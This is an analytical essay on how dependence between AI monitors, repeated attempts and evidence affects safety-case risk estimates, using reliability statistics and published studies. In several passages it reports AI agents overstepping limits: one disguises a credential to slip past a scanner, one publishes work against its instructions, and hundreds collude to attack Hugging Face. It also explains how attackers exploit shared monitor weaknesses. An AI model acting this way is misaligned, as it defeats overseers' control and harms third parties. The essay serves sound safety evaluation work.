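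The main objection to this model is that β usually comes from records of other systems, and a ratio that holds for pumps in one plant may not hold for different equipment elsewhere. AI developers also lack the decades of failure records that the nuclear industry has. In addition, the model assumes that a shared cause disables every safeguard at once. That fits a logging outage, but an attempt that is hard to detect may get past one monitor and not the other.

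The following estimates all start from the same two 5% miss rates.

| Method | Both miss | Share of A's misses that B also misses |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.25% | 5% |
| Beta-factor, β = 10% | 0.70% | 14% |
| Square-root | 1.12% | 22% |
| Difficulty example | 1.69% | 34% |
| Fréchet upper bound | 5% | 100% |

If the company's limit is 1%, as in the earlier test of A and B, the agent passes in the first two rows and fails in the others. Under the beta-factor model, it fails once β exceeds about 16%. Calculating this break-even value is more useful than choosing a β and reporting the result, because the reviewer learns how much dependence the case can tolerate.

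### An experiment with 27 programs

In the 1980s, supporters of N-version programming hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and combining the outputs by vote. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that the versions would fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

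Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove mistakes that several versions shared. The researchers then ran every version on the same million inputs and compared the answers with those of a trusted reference program.

The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives 127 as the number of shared failures expected if the versions failed independently. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, which is too large to be due to chance.

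Dependence varied greatly from pair to pair. Version 12 failed on only 0.04% of inputs overall, but it failed on all 71 inputs where version 7, written at the other university, failed. Many other pairs never failed together. An average level of dependence would have been badly wrong for both kinds of pair.

Some of the shared failures came from the same misunderstanding. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task were hardest, the programmers gave very similar answers, as the difficulty model would suggest.

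Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three versions deciding by majority vote were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average doesn't support a claim about any particular group.

The experiment set off a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the result on casual development, student programmers and too little testing. They said their own, more disciplined experiments had produced different results. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults and had not published a test of whether failures coincided. Counting identical faults can miss coincident failures, because unrelated faults in two programs can make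 both fail on the same input.

The best evidence against the critics came from a NASA-led experiment with 20 program versions written at four universities. Its development method was close to UCLA's, and one of the critics took part in the analysis, which also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. The critics could still be right that more careful development reduces shared failures, but at the time of the reply nobody had run a controlled comparison. Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the one program they studied.

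### The same test with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. It used 69 combinations of coding agent and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance test. The table combines the two experiments, using Shape of Code's expected and observed numbers of joint failures for a million inputs.

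| Programs | Versions | Joint failures if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 27 | 127 | 1,255 |
| Coding agents, Pascal | 13 | 6 | 426 |
| Coding agents, Python | 18 | 57 | 424 |
| Coding agents, Rust | 17 | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed together less often than the students' did, but the gap between prediction and observation was wider in Pascal and Rust, where assuming independence underestimated joint failures by a factor of about 70. The observed counts are almost the same in all three languages, possibly because the same few hundred inputs were hard for agents in any language, though the totals alone can't confirm this. Changing the programming language seems to have done little to diversify the failures.

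### Shared errors among language models

Many AI monitors are language models, so evidence about language models' errors is more directly relevant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Agreement was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and for more accurate models. A developer that replaces two monitors with more accurate ones may therefore benefit less from having a second monitor than it expects.

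A reviewer needs to know how often two monitors are both wrong, but the main measure in that study isn't a joint miss rate. A monitor either raises an alarm or doesn't, so two monitors that both miss a theft have always made the same error. The researchers found similar results with other measures, including agreement on questions that at least one model got wrong.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper cites for human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training left the average correlation almost unchanged. Some of the correlation would arise with any forecasters, because an event that surprises everyone pushes all their errors in the same direction.

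Even a low correlation can greatly increase the joint failure rate when failures are rare. In the example with easy and hard attempts, the correlation between the two monitors' misses is 0.30, yet the joint miss rate is nearly seven times the estimate that assumes independence. A reviewer should ask for the number of shared misses, because a correlation of 0.3 may sound reassuring.

The way researchers run a test can also create dependence. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Within a single model, Ali detected no such groups when the answers were drawn independently, but did detect them when all the questions in one run shared a random seed or a set of example answers in the prompt. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill came from a preference for certain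 answer letters, and that pattern depended on one small model.

Ali's findings are consistent with the evidence of shared errors, because a question that every model gets wrong would not show up as part of such a group. But the findings give developers a reason to test monitors with the prompts and settings they will have in deployment. If two monitors share a prompt only during the test, the test may exaggerate their dependence, and if they share one only in deployment, the test may miss that dependence.

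These studies cover programs, exam-style questions and forecasts. They make it implausible to assume by default that two safety classifiers fail independently. But none of them measured how often two such classifiers miss the same harmful request, so a safety case can't take its joint miss rate from them.

### Comparing alignment techniques by failure mode

When nobody can measure how often safeguards fail together, a developer can still ask which conditions would defeat each one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) does this for seven techniques meant to make AI systems safe through training or design.

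The paper considers seven failure modes, or conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. The table shows six of them for four techniques. Two of the techniques, human feedback and AI feedback, train a model on ratings of its answers. The third is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. The fourth, representation engineering, changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.

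| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | May fail | May fail | May fail | Not affected |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | May fail | May fail | Not affected | May fail |
| AI systems collude | Not affected | May fail | May fail | Not affected |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | May fail | May fail | May fail | Not affected |
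| Judging a task is no easier than doing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | Not affected |
| Models generalise dangerously from safety training | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

Human feedback and AI feedback share five of the six weaknesses, so using both adds little protection against them. Debate and representation engineering share only one. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, though it is not yet clear whether debate works in practice. The seventh condition is that developers are unwilling to pay for a technique or accept weaker performance. It mainly affects the more radical proposals, which avoid several of the other weaknesses.

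This is an analysis of arguments and earlier findings, not a measurement, and the paper describes it as exploratory and uncertain. "May fail" could stand for a probability of 2% or 90%, and two techniques that may fail in the same condition need not fail in the same case. The paper covers general failure modes, which makes overlap more likely than if it had included weaknesses specific to each technique. It leaves out monitoring and other measures that limit the harm from a misaligned system. A reviewer could use a similar table for the company's monitors to decide which conditions to test, but not to work out what number to put in the safety case.

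### Running every safeguard on the same attempts

The most direct way to measure dependence is to run all the safeguards on the same attempts and record which attempts each one misses. Every safeguard has to keep running after another raises an alarm, because otherwise the test can't show how a later safeguard would have handled the attempts that an earlier one stopped. The developer should then publish a joint table giving the number of attempts for every combination of results.

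The joint table below shows what the company might find if it staged 10,000 attempts in the same proportions as the difficulty example. The figures are invented.

| Type of attempt | Both miss | Only A misses | Only B misses | Both catch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 89 | 89 | 8,821 | 9,000 |
| Hard | 168 | 242 | 242 | 348 | 1,000 |
| All | 169 | 331 | 331 | 9,169 | 10,000 |

A reviewer can read off the joint miss rate, 1.69%, and calculate any conditional rate. For example, B missed 169 of the 500 attempts that A missed, or 34%. With 169 shared misses, the 95% interval for the joint rate is about 1.4% to 2.0%. A test with 1,000 attempts and 17 shared misses would give a wider interval, from 1.0% to 2.7%.

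Separate rows for each type of attempt matter because the amount of dependence changes with the mix. Each monitor misses 41% of the hard attempts, and both miss 16.8%, which is 41% of 41%, so the monitors look independent on hard attempts alone. The dependence in the bottom row comes from mixing easy attempts with hard ones. A developer who tested only hard attempts could truthfully report no sign of dependence, then wrongly multiply 5% by 5% to get the joint miss rate in use.

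A joint table also misses any shared cause that doesn't arise during the test. If the logging service never fails while the company is staging attempts, the table won't reflect the effect of outages. The company would have to run the test in the live system long enough to include some outages, or estimate how often they occur and add their effect separately.

### Estimating attempts that every monitor missed

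In actual use, nobody knows how many attempts there were, so the "both miss" column is blank. It can be estimated with capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

Two monitors can play the part of the two catches. If A and B catch attempts independently, B should catch the same share of A's catches as of all attempts, which leads to the formula:

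estimated number missed by both = (caught by A only × caught by B only) / caught by both

Suppose the 10,000 attempts in the joint table had been real. The company would see 331 attempts that only A caught, 331 that only B caught and 9,169 that both caught. The formula gives 331 × 331 / 9,169 ≈ 12 attempts missed by both, but the true number is 169.

Positive dependence causes this undercount. The attempts that A catches are mostly easy to detect, so B catches 96.5% of them, compared with 95% of all attempts. The formula uses 96.5% as B's overall catch rate, so it gives a very small estimate of how many attempts got past both monitors. If a reviewer has reason to expect positive dependence, the estimate is useful only as a rough minimum. Negative dependence would make the estimate too high.

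Sorting the attempts by type can correct the error. Applying the formula separately to each type gives about 1 missed easy attempt and 168 missed hard ones, which adds up to the right total. This works because the monitors in the example are independent within each type. Real types will contain easier and harder cases of their own, so some undercount will usually remain. No formula based on the two lists can count attempts that neither monitor could ever catch. A random review of unflagged activity can reveal such attempts if the reviewer doesn't share the monitors' weaknesses.

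### Adversaries who look for the joint weakness

All these estimates are averages over some mix of attempts. When the online magazine Foom posted its article on Dung and Mai's paper to the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that this way of thinking comes from fields without an intelligent opponent. The commenter argued that a capable adversary can make failures coincide that normally would not, which makes the usual correlation irrelevant, but allowed that the analysis might help with current systems. The article's author accepted the criticism.

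The objection is right about averages. In the joint table, both monitors miss 1.69% of attempts, but an adversary who makes only hard attempts would get past both 16.8% of the time. One who found a single method that both monitors always miss would succeed every time. The objection is less fair to the paper, since two of the conditions Dung and Mai examine, collusion and faked good behaviour, already involve AI systems working against their safeguards. Shared weaknesses also matter more when someone is looking for them, so it is still worth identifying them in advance.

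A safety case can avoid estimating dependence by using the upper bound on how often the monitors fail together. The monitors' overall miss rates give a bound of 5%, but an adversary who makes only hard attempts would exceed it. The bound therefore has to come from the hard attempts alone, which give 41%, and few safety cases could pass with a figure that high.

The alternative is to have a red team attack all the safeguards at once, as in the misuse safety case by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues. If the team gets through, the developer learns that the safeguards can fail together. If it doesn't, the strength of the evidence depends on how the team's skill, time and access compare with those of the adversary in the safety case.

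## Accounting for repeated attempts and for which failures do harm

A joint miss rate describes a single attempt. To estimate the risk of a whole deployment, a developer also needs to know how many attempts people or agents will make, whether the most persistent of them are also the most capable, and how much damage the successful attempts will do. Assuming independence at any of these steps can make the estimate too high or too low.

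### A hundred attempts on one target

Suppose an attacker tries 100 times to steal from one customer's database, and that on average 1% of attempts on such databases get past every safeguard. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability that all *k* of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With *p* at 1% and *k* at 100, this gives 63%.

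Now suppose that one database in 50 has a flaw that lets through half of all attempts, while the other 49 let through none. The average success rate is still 1%. But an attacker who picks one database at random and stays with it has only a 2% chance of success, because at least one of 100 attempts is almost certain to work on the flawed database and none can work on any other. When *p* differs between targets, the developer has to apply the formula to each target and average the results, because putting the average *p* into the formula gives the wrong answer.

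The table compares three invented sets of targets, each with an average success rate of 1%. The rates in the middle row follow a beta distribution (α = 0.1, β = 9.9), which describes quantities between 0 and 1.

| Success rates of the targets | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Spread widely around 1% | 1% | 7.0% | 22% | 37% |
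| One in 50 at 50%, the rest at 0% | 1% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Every row averages one success per 100 attempts, but in the bottom row all the successes occur on the flawed databases. An attacker succeeds about 50 times on one of these, though only one success was needed.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the simple formula is always an upper bound when success rates vary in this way. The curve (1 − p)^k bends upwards, so its average over many values of *p* is higher than its value at the average *p* (Jensen's inequality). The chance that every attempt fails is therefore higher than the simple formula implies, and the chance that at least one succeeds is lower. The paper is about language models that try a problem many times, but the same mathematics applies to attackers. With more attempts, the chance of success levels off at the share of targets that are not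 completely closed, which is 2% in the bottom row.

Positive dependence therefore lowers the risk here, whereas it raised the risk for redundant safeguards. In Eckhardt and Lee's formula, variance adds to the chance that two monitors both fail, and in the same way it adds to the chance that two attempts both succeed. An attacker needs only one success, and the chance of that is the sum of the two success rates minus the chance that both succeed. If *m* is the average success rate and Var(p) is its variance across targets:

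P(at least one succeeds) = 2m − m² − Var(p)

With the flawed databases, the variance is 0.0049, which lowers this chance from 1.99% to 1.5%.

This reduction applies only to an attacker who stays with one target. An attacker who tries a different randomly chosen database each time has a 1% chance on every attempt, however the risk is spread across databases, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is back to 63%. The company's risk is higher still. If 100 customers each face 100 attempts on their own database, and each database has a 1 in 50 chance of being flawed, the chance that at least one customer loses data is 87%. A reviewer should find out whether the chance of "at least one" success in a safety case refers to one target, one attacker or the whole company.

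Dependence between monitors can also raise the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds, while dependence between attempts lowers it. In the earlier difficulty example, 0.01% of easy attempts and 16.8% of hard ones get past both monitors, or 1.69% on average. Suppose 10% of attackers make only hard attempts, the rest make only easy ones, and everyone tries 20 times. About 9.9% of attackers succeed at least once. A developer who uses the correct 1.69% but applies it to every attacker estimates 29%. One who also assumes that the monitors fail independently estimates 4.9%, which is closer to 9.9% only because the two errors partly cancel.

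### Measuring dependence between attempts

The usual measure of how similar repeated attempts on the same target are is the intraclass correlation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it, for AI agents, as the share of all variation in results that comes from differences between tasks, as opposed to differences between runs of the same task. For attempts that either succeed or fail, it is:

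ρ = Var(p) / [m(1 − m)]

It is 0 if every target has the same success rate and 1 if each target has a success rate of either 0% or 100%. It is about 0.09 in the middle row of the table and 0.49 in the bottom row.

A test that repeats attempts on a few targets contains less information than its size suggests. Bay and Yearick use a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent attempts that would estimate the average success rate equally well:

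effective number of attempts = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For the middle row, 100 attempts on one target count as 10 independent ones, and no number of attempts on that target can count as more than 11. This matters for the rule of three, which puts the success rate below 1% after 300 independent attempts without a success. Suppose the company makes 300 attempts on three databases, 100 on each. If one database in 50 has the flaw, the test will find nothing 94% of the time, even though the average success rate is 1%.

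The effective number can't replace *k* in the formula for at least one success. Using 10 instead of 100 in the middle row would give 9.6%, but the correct figure is 22%.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, shows how strongly the outcomes of repeated attempts can depend on one another. In one group of 48 tasks, the agent GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded in all three attempts on 31% of tasks and in at least one attempt on 54%. If the attempts had been independent, with the same success rate on every task, the 31% figure would imply a success rate of about 68% per attempt, and the agent would have succeeded at least once on 97% of tasks. In another group of 18 tasks, neither this agent nor Claude Sonnet 5 solved any task in three attempts.

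*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits probability models to records of agents' runs, says that both of these measures assume independent runs. The assumption matters if a company hopes to improve an AI reviewer by running it three times and acting on any alarm, because the three runs have nearly identical weaknesses. If the reviewer's results resembled the agent's on the 48 tasks, it would miss 46% of thefts in all three runs, compared with 3% if the runs were independent.

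### How success grows with repeated sampling

Language models choose their words partly at random, so someone who sends the same harmful request many times may eventually get an answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without using any technique to get around their training. They compared one reply to each request with 10,000 replies.

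| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The fifth model, Llama-3.2-1B, rose from 16.6% to 99.5%. These results undermine any safety case that tests each request once and treats a refusal as final. Success rates also vary greatly between requests. If every request to Llama-3.1-8B had the same 1.6% chance of producing a harmful reply on each try, practically all of them would have produced one within 10,000 tries, but 26% never did. The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because the single replies always used the model's most likely next word and the 10,000 replies included random variation.

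An expected number is easy to mistake for a probability, and Angell and colleagues do so in a footnote. They consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, and equate the probability of at least one harmful reply with the expected number of harmful replies, which is 1. If the queries are independent, the probability is about 63%. The probability and the expected number are nearly equal only when the expected number is far below 1.

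Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why success across a set of requests grows more slowly than the simple formula predicts. They used existing data on models solving 128 mathematics problems and on attempts to get harmful answers to 159 requests. Results on each problem or request followed 1 − (1 − p)^k. But the average across them approached 100% much more slowly, as a power law, because a few had extremely low success rates and went thousands of attempts without a success. The exception was a version of Llama 3 that gave a harmful answer to every request within the number of attempts allowed. Without a group of highly resistant requests, its average rose faster than a power law.

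A developer can also make the opposite mistake of underestimating the effect of more attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict success after 1,000 attempts per request from the results of 100. Applying the simple formula separately to each request's observed success rate gave an average error of 12 percentage points, and in their main comparison it never overestimated. A request with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimated rate of zero, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed. But a request with a true rate of 0.1% has a 90% chance of no successes in 100 attempts and a 63% chance of at least one in 1,000.

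Fitting a beta distribution to all the requests together cut the average error to 1.7 points, because the fitted curve allows for rates too small to show up in 100 attempts. Feng and colleagues also found that one attack method had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. A safeguard that does better in a test with one attempt per request may therefore do worse against people who keep trying.

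A reviewer can't compare success rates without knowing how many attempts each one allows. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that counting a request as successful if any attempt works changes what the test measures, and that anyone can raise the resulting rate by trying more often. In its experiments, changing how randomly a model chose its words left the average single-attempt success rate mostly flat except at the highest settings, but greatly changed the variation between requests. Two configurations can therefore have the same single-attempt rate and very different rates after 100 attempts.

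Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study a deployment in which people send many different requests once each. If *p* is the chance that a given request gets a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is one minus the product of (1 − *p*) over all the requests. Most of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest *p*, so the researchers extrapolate from the ten highest values in a small test. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts this accurate can help spot a problem before release, but they are too imprecise to show that a system narrowly meets a limit. The method also assumes that the test requests resemble those in use and that attackers don't adapt.

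### Attempts that build on earlier ones

The simple formula and its average over targets both assume that each target's success rate stays the same across attempts. This assumption fails when attackers learn from failed attempts. Business Standard, reporting on a paper that Anthropic published on 13 November 2026, describes models that refuse a request at first but provide the information after several follow-up questions. Anthropic recommends simulating whole conversations and failing the model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. Evaluators then score each conversation as a whole and don't have to assume that its messages are independent.

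AI agents can adapt in the same way. OpenAI's July 2026 post on long-running models describes one that set off a scanner when it tried to use a credential. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner would not recognise it, and stated this purpose in its reasoning. The scanner's miss rate on first attempts would have been a poor guide to its miss rate on second attempts.

The chain rule still works if each rate is conditional on the failures before it. Let p₁ be the success rate on the first attempt, p₂ the rate on the second among attackers whose first attempt failed, and so on:

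P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k)

Suppose an attacker's success rate starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points after every failure, so it reaches 10% on the hundredth attempt. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then 99.5%. A developer who measured only first attempts and used the simple formula would estimate 9.5%.

The conditional rates can also fall. In the example with flawed databases, an attacker whose first attempt fails has about a 0.5% chance on the second, because the failure makes it less likely that the database is flawed. Rates fall too if the company bans accounts or fixes weaknesses after failed attempts. A reviewer should ask for success rates by attempt number, counting only attackers who have not yet succeeded. A rising rate suggests learning, and a falling one suggests differences between targets or a response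 by the company. A flat rate could mean that nothing changes between attempts, or that these effects cancel out.

### Persistent attackers who are also more capable

So far, we have assumed that every attacker makes the same number of attempts. But some people try once and others try for weeks, and their success rates may differ too. Let *N* be the number of attempts from an account and *p* its success rate per attempt. The account's expected number of successes is *Np*, and the developer needs the average of *Np* over all accounts. A developer is likely to have the separate averages of *N* and *p*, and to multiply those instead.

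The difference between the two calculations is the covariance, which measures whether *N* and *p* tend to be high in the same accounts. Writing E for an average over accounts, the definition is:

Cov(N, p) = E[(N − E[N])(p − E[p])]

Multiplying out the brackets gives E[Np] − E[N]E[p], so:

E[Np] = E[N]E[p] + Cov(N, p)

The invented example below has 1,000 accounts that each make at least one attempt.

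| Accounts | Attempts per account | Success rate per attempt | Total attempts | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 casual | 1 | 0.1% | 900 | 0.9 |
| 100 persistent | 91 | 2% | 9,100 | 182 |
| All 1,000 | 10 on average | 0.29%, averaged over accounts | 10,000 | 182.9 |

The true average is about 0.183 successes per account. Multiplying the averages gives 10 × 0.29% = 0.029, less than a sixth of that. The difference, 0.154, is the covariance.

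Both averages are correct, but 0.29% gives every account equal weight, while the persistent accounts make 91% of the attempts. Averaged over attempts, the success rate is 1.83%, and multiplying this by 10 gives the right answer. A reviewer should therefore check whether a reported success rate is averaged over people or over attempts. If each member of a red team makes the same number of attempts, the result is an average over people, which should not be multiplied by the average number of attempts.

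The covariance can also be negative. Automated scripts may make thousands of crude attempts while a skilled thief makes one, and attackers who succeed early may stop. Suppose 10% of accounts still make 91 attempts and 10% still have a 2% success rate, but no account belongs to both groups. The average falls to 0.012 successes per account. In this example, the same average number of attempts (10) and average success rate (0.29%) are therefore compatible with anywhere from 0.012 to 0.183 successes per account.

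To count the accounts that ever succeed, the company has to combine this calculation with the formula for repeated attempts. A persistent account has an 84% chance of at least one success in 91 attempts, so about 85 of the 1,000 accounts get through at least once. That figure is the better measure if a single success exposes everything an account can reach, while the figure of 183 is better if each success exposes new data.

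OpenAI's post describes a case in which attempts and success rose together. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox. The new model often kept trying, and once, on a part of the task that earlier models had given up on, it found a weakness after an hour and published its work on a public site against its instructions. One incident isn't enough to separate the effect of persistence from that of greater ability, but a developer who used the older models' attempt rate or success rate would have underestimated the risk, and one who used both would have underestimated it further.

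### Whether the missed attempts are the serious ones

The last rate in the chain, the share of missed attempts that do serious harm, raises the same problem. Suppose the monitors miss 10 out of 100 attempts, and 10 of the 100 would cause serious harm if they succeeded. Between 0 and 10 attempts could be both missed and serious. Assuming independence gives an average of 1, but the true number could be ten times higher, or zero.

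The chance that monitors miss an attempt could plausibly fall or rise with its severity. Developers often tune monitors to recognise the worst behaviour, and large thefts may leave more traces than small ones, so the attempts that monitors miss may be mostly trivial. But an attacker with a serious aim has more reason to hide it, and serious attempts may be too rare to give developers many examples for training monitors.

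OpenAI's post reports that after the long-running model misbehaved, the company added a monitor that follows an entire session, along with other safeguards. It then replayed "a small set" of situations from internal use in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than the earlier ones had, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low-severity. If that pattern is general, severe misbehaviour is less likely to be missed than minor misbehaviour, and multiplying the overall miss rate by the rate of severe misbehaviour would overstate the risk.

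The evidence is weak because OpenAI doesn't state how many situations it replayed or how many actions the safeguards missed. If *n* independent misses are all minor, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of misses that are serious is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The rule of three approximates this exact limit, but too roughly for very small samples.

| Misses, all minor | Serious share of misses could be as high as |
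|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

If the replay had ten misses, a developer would have to multiply the miss rate by 26%, not zero, to get a cautious estimate.

OpenAI does not report what share of all attempts were serious, so even the direction of the dependence is uncertain. If 10% of the replayed actions were serious and misses were unrelated to severity, ten misses would all be minor 35% of the time. If half were serious, that would happen only about 0.1% of the time, so ten minor misses would be strong evidence that the safeguards catch serious actions more reliably than minor ones.

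Two of the examples of low-severity misses are actions that failed. In one, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran. In the other, the model tried and failed to enter computing environments belonging to other employees. If these actions count as minor because they failed, part of the good result comes from luck or from other safeguards. A reviewer needs to know whether severity describes what an action did or what it could have done, to avoid counting those safeguards twice.

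OpenAI also notes that a replayed model doesn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour, because of randomness and imperfections in the reconstructed setting. A replay in which the model behaves well doesn't show what the safeguards would have missed, so it should not count as a catch. As with the reconstructed Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was testing safeguards on the kind of failure that had prompted them.

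### Seven hundred agents and one discovery

In July, hundreds of AI agents took part in a prohibited attack on Hugging Face within a few hours. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how this happened. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of security tasks and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and about 700 of these joined the attack.

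An agent's chance of attacking depended heavily on what other agents had found and shared. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. Participation on the board had been about 20% before one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers and others learned of it. A safety case that treated each agent as an independent trial would record 700 attempts, a rate of at most 3.5% per agent if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000.

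The agents also had much in common before they exchanged any messages. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single internal research model. They used the same software repository, which made the message board possible. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and METR found that this drove them to look for ways to cheat. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. A large share of the agents also stopped at the same moment, from a common cause that METR could not establish.

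METR's data cover slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Its staff relied on AI agents for much of the analysis and found errors in that work. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but errors of that size would not make the agents' decisions look independent.

Suppose, for example, that a company launches 20,000 agents at a time. In one launch out of 20, a shared discovery leads 700 of them to attack, and in the other 19, none do. The average is 35 attackers per launch, or 0.175% of agents. A developer who assumed that the agents act independently would expect about 35 attackers in every launch and would consider a launch with no attackers practically impossible, even though 95% of launches have none.

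Dependence makes an attack less likely in any one launch, as it did for repeated attempts on one target, but it also makes each attack 20 times as large. If harm grew in proportion to the number of attackers, the average harm would be the same with or without dependence. METR's account suggests that harm can grow faster than that. The agents shared discoveries, divided up the work and reached milestones that METR thinks even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. The average harm would then be higher than independence predicts, even though attacks are rarer. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues put this risk from systems acting together in a separate step of their framework.

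Launches without attacks are also weak evidence of safety. In the invented example, a company that ran ten launches with 200,000 agents in total would see no attacks 60% of the time. If it then treated the agents as independent and applied the rule of three, it would put the attack rate below 0.0015%, less than a hundredth of the true average. The relevant sample size is the number of launches, and ten launches without an attack can't rule out a collective attack in as many as one launch in four.

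## Allowing for doubt about the argument itself

The rates so far describe how often something happens. A decision-maker also needs to know how likely it is that those rates, and the reasoning that combines them, are right. Suppose the company claims rates of at most 0.01% for attempts, 2% for misses by both monitors and 25% for serious harm (the invented figures from earlier). It concludes that at most 5 sessions in 10 million end in serious theft. A reviewer who has some doubt about each claim has to work out how much to doubt that conclusion.

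### Claims that rest on the same evidence

Much of the company's evidence might come from the agent's written reasoning. The company could have counted attempts by searching the reasoning for plans to steal, built monitors that read it, and used what the agent wrote about its aims to judge how harmful the missed attempts were. If the reasoning is a poor guide to what the agent does, all three claims lose their support together.

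A reviewer might see a 5% chance that the reasoning is unreliable, in which case all three claims are false. If the reasoning is reliable, each claim still has a separate 2% chance of being false. The total doubt about each claim is then 6.9%. The table compares this case with three independent doubts of 6.9% each.

| Outcome | Independent doubts | Shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim is false | 19.3% | 10.6% |
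| All three claims are false | 0.03% | 5.0% |

As with failures of safeguards, overlap between doubts strengthens a case that needs every claim to hold, like the company's, and weakens one whose claims are backups for one another. Shared evidence also affects which further work would reduce doubt the most. Establishing that the reasoning is reliable would cut the total doubt from 10.6% to 5.9%, while removing the 2% doubt specific to one claim would cut it only to 8.8%.

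### Adding up the doubts

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing safety cases. Their paper *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) assesses confidence from four perspectives: logical soundness, probability, challenges to the argument, and the risks that remain. The challenges are expressed as "defeaters", which are reasons a claim or step might be wrong. The method's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), calls for developers to record the defeaters and how they dealt with each.

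The method's most cautious rule for probabilities is that the doubt in a claim is at most the sum of the doubts in the claims that support it. This is the union bound applied to doubts, so it holds however the doubts depend on one another. In the example, it puts the doubt at no more than 3 × 6.9% = 20.7%, about twice the true figure of 10.6%.

The rule covers only the supporting claims that appear in the case, and it assumes that together they establish the top claim. A complete version needs one more term:

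doubt in top claim ≤ sum of doubts in supporting claims + doubt in the step

The doubt in the step is the probability that the top claim is false even though every supporting claim is true. This could happen because the argument lacks a claim, such as one about the unmonitored backup system, or because its reasoning is invalid, as when a developer multiplies two rates that should not be multiplied. Assurance 2.0 attaches a "sideclaim" to each step to state the conditions under which the step works. If the reviewer has 3% doubt about the company's sideclaim, the total doubt could be as high as 23.7%, so the reviewer can be at least 76% confident that serious thefts occur in no more than 5 sessions in 10 million.

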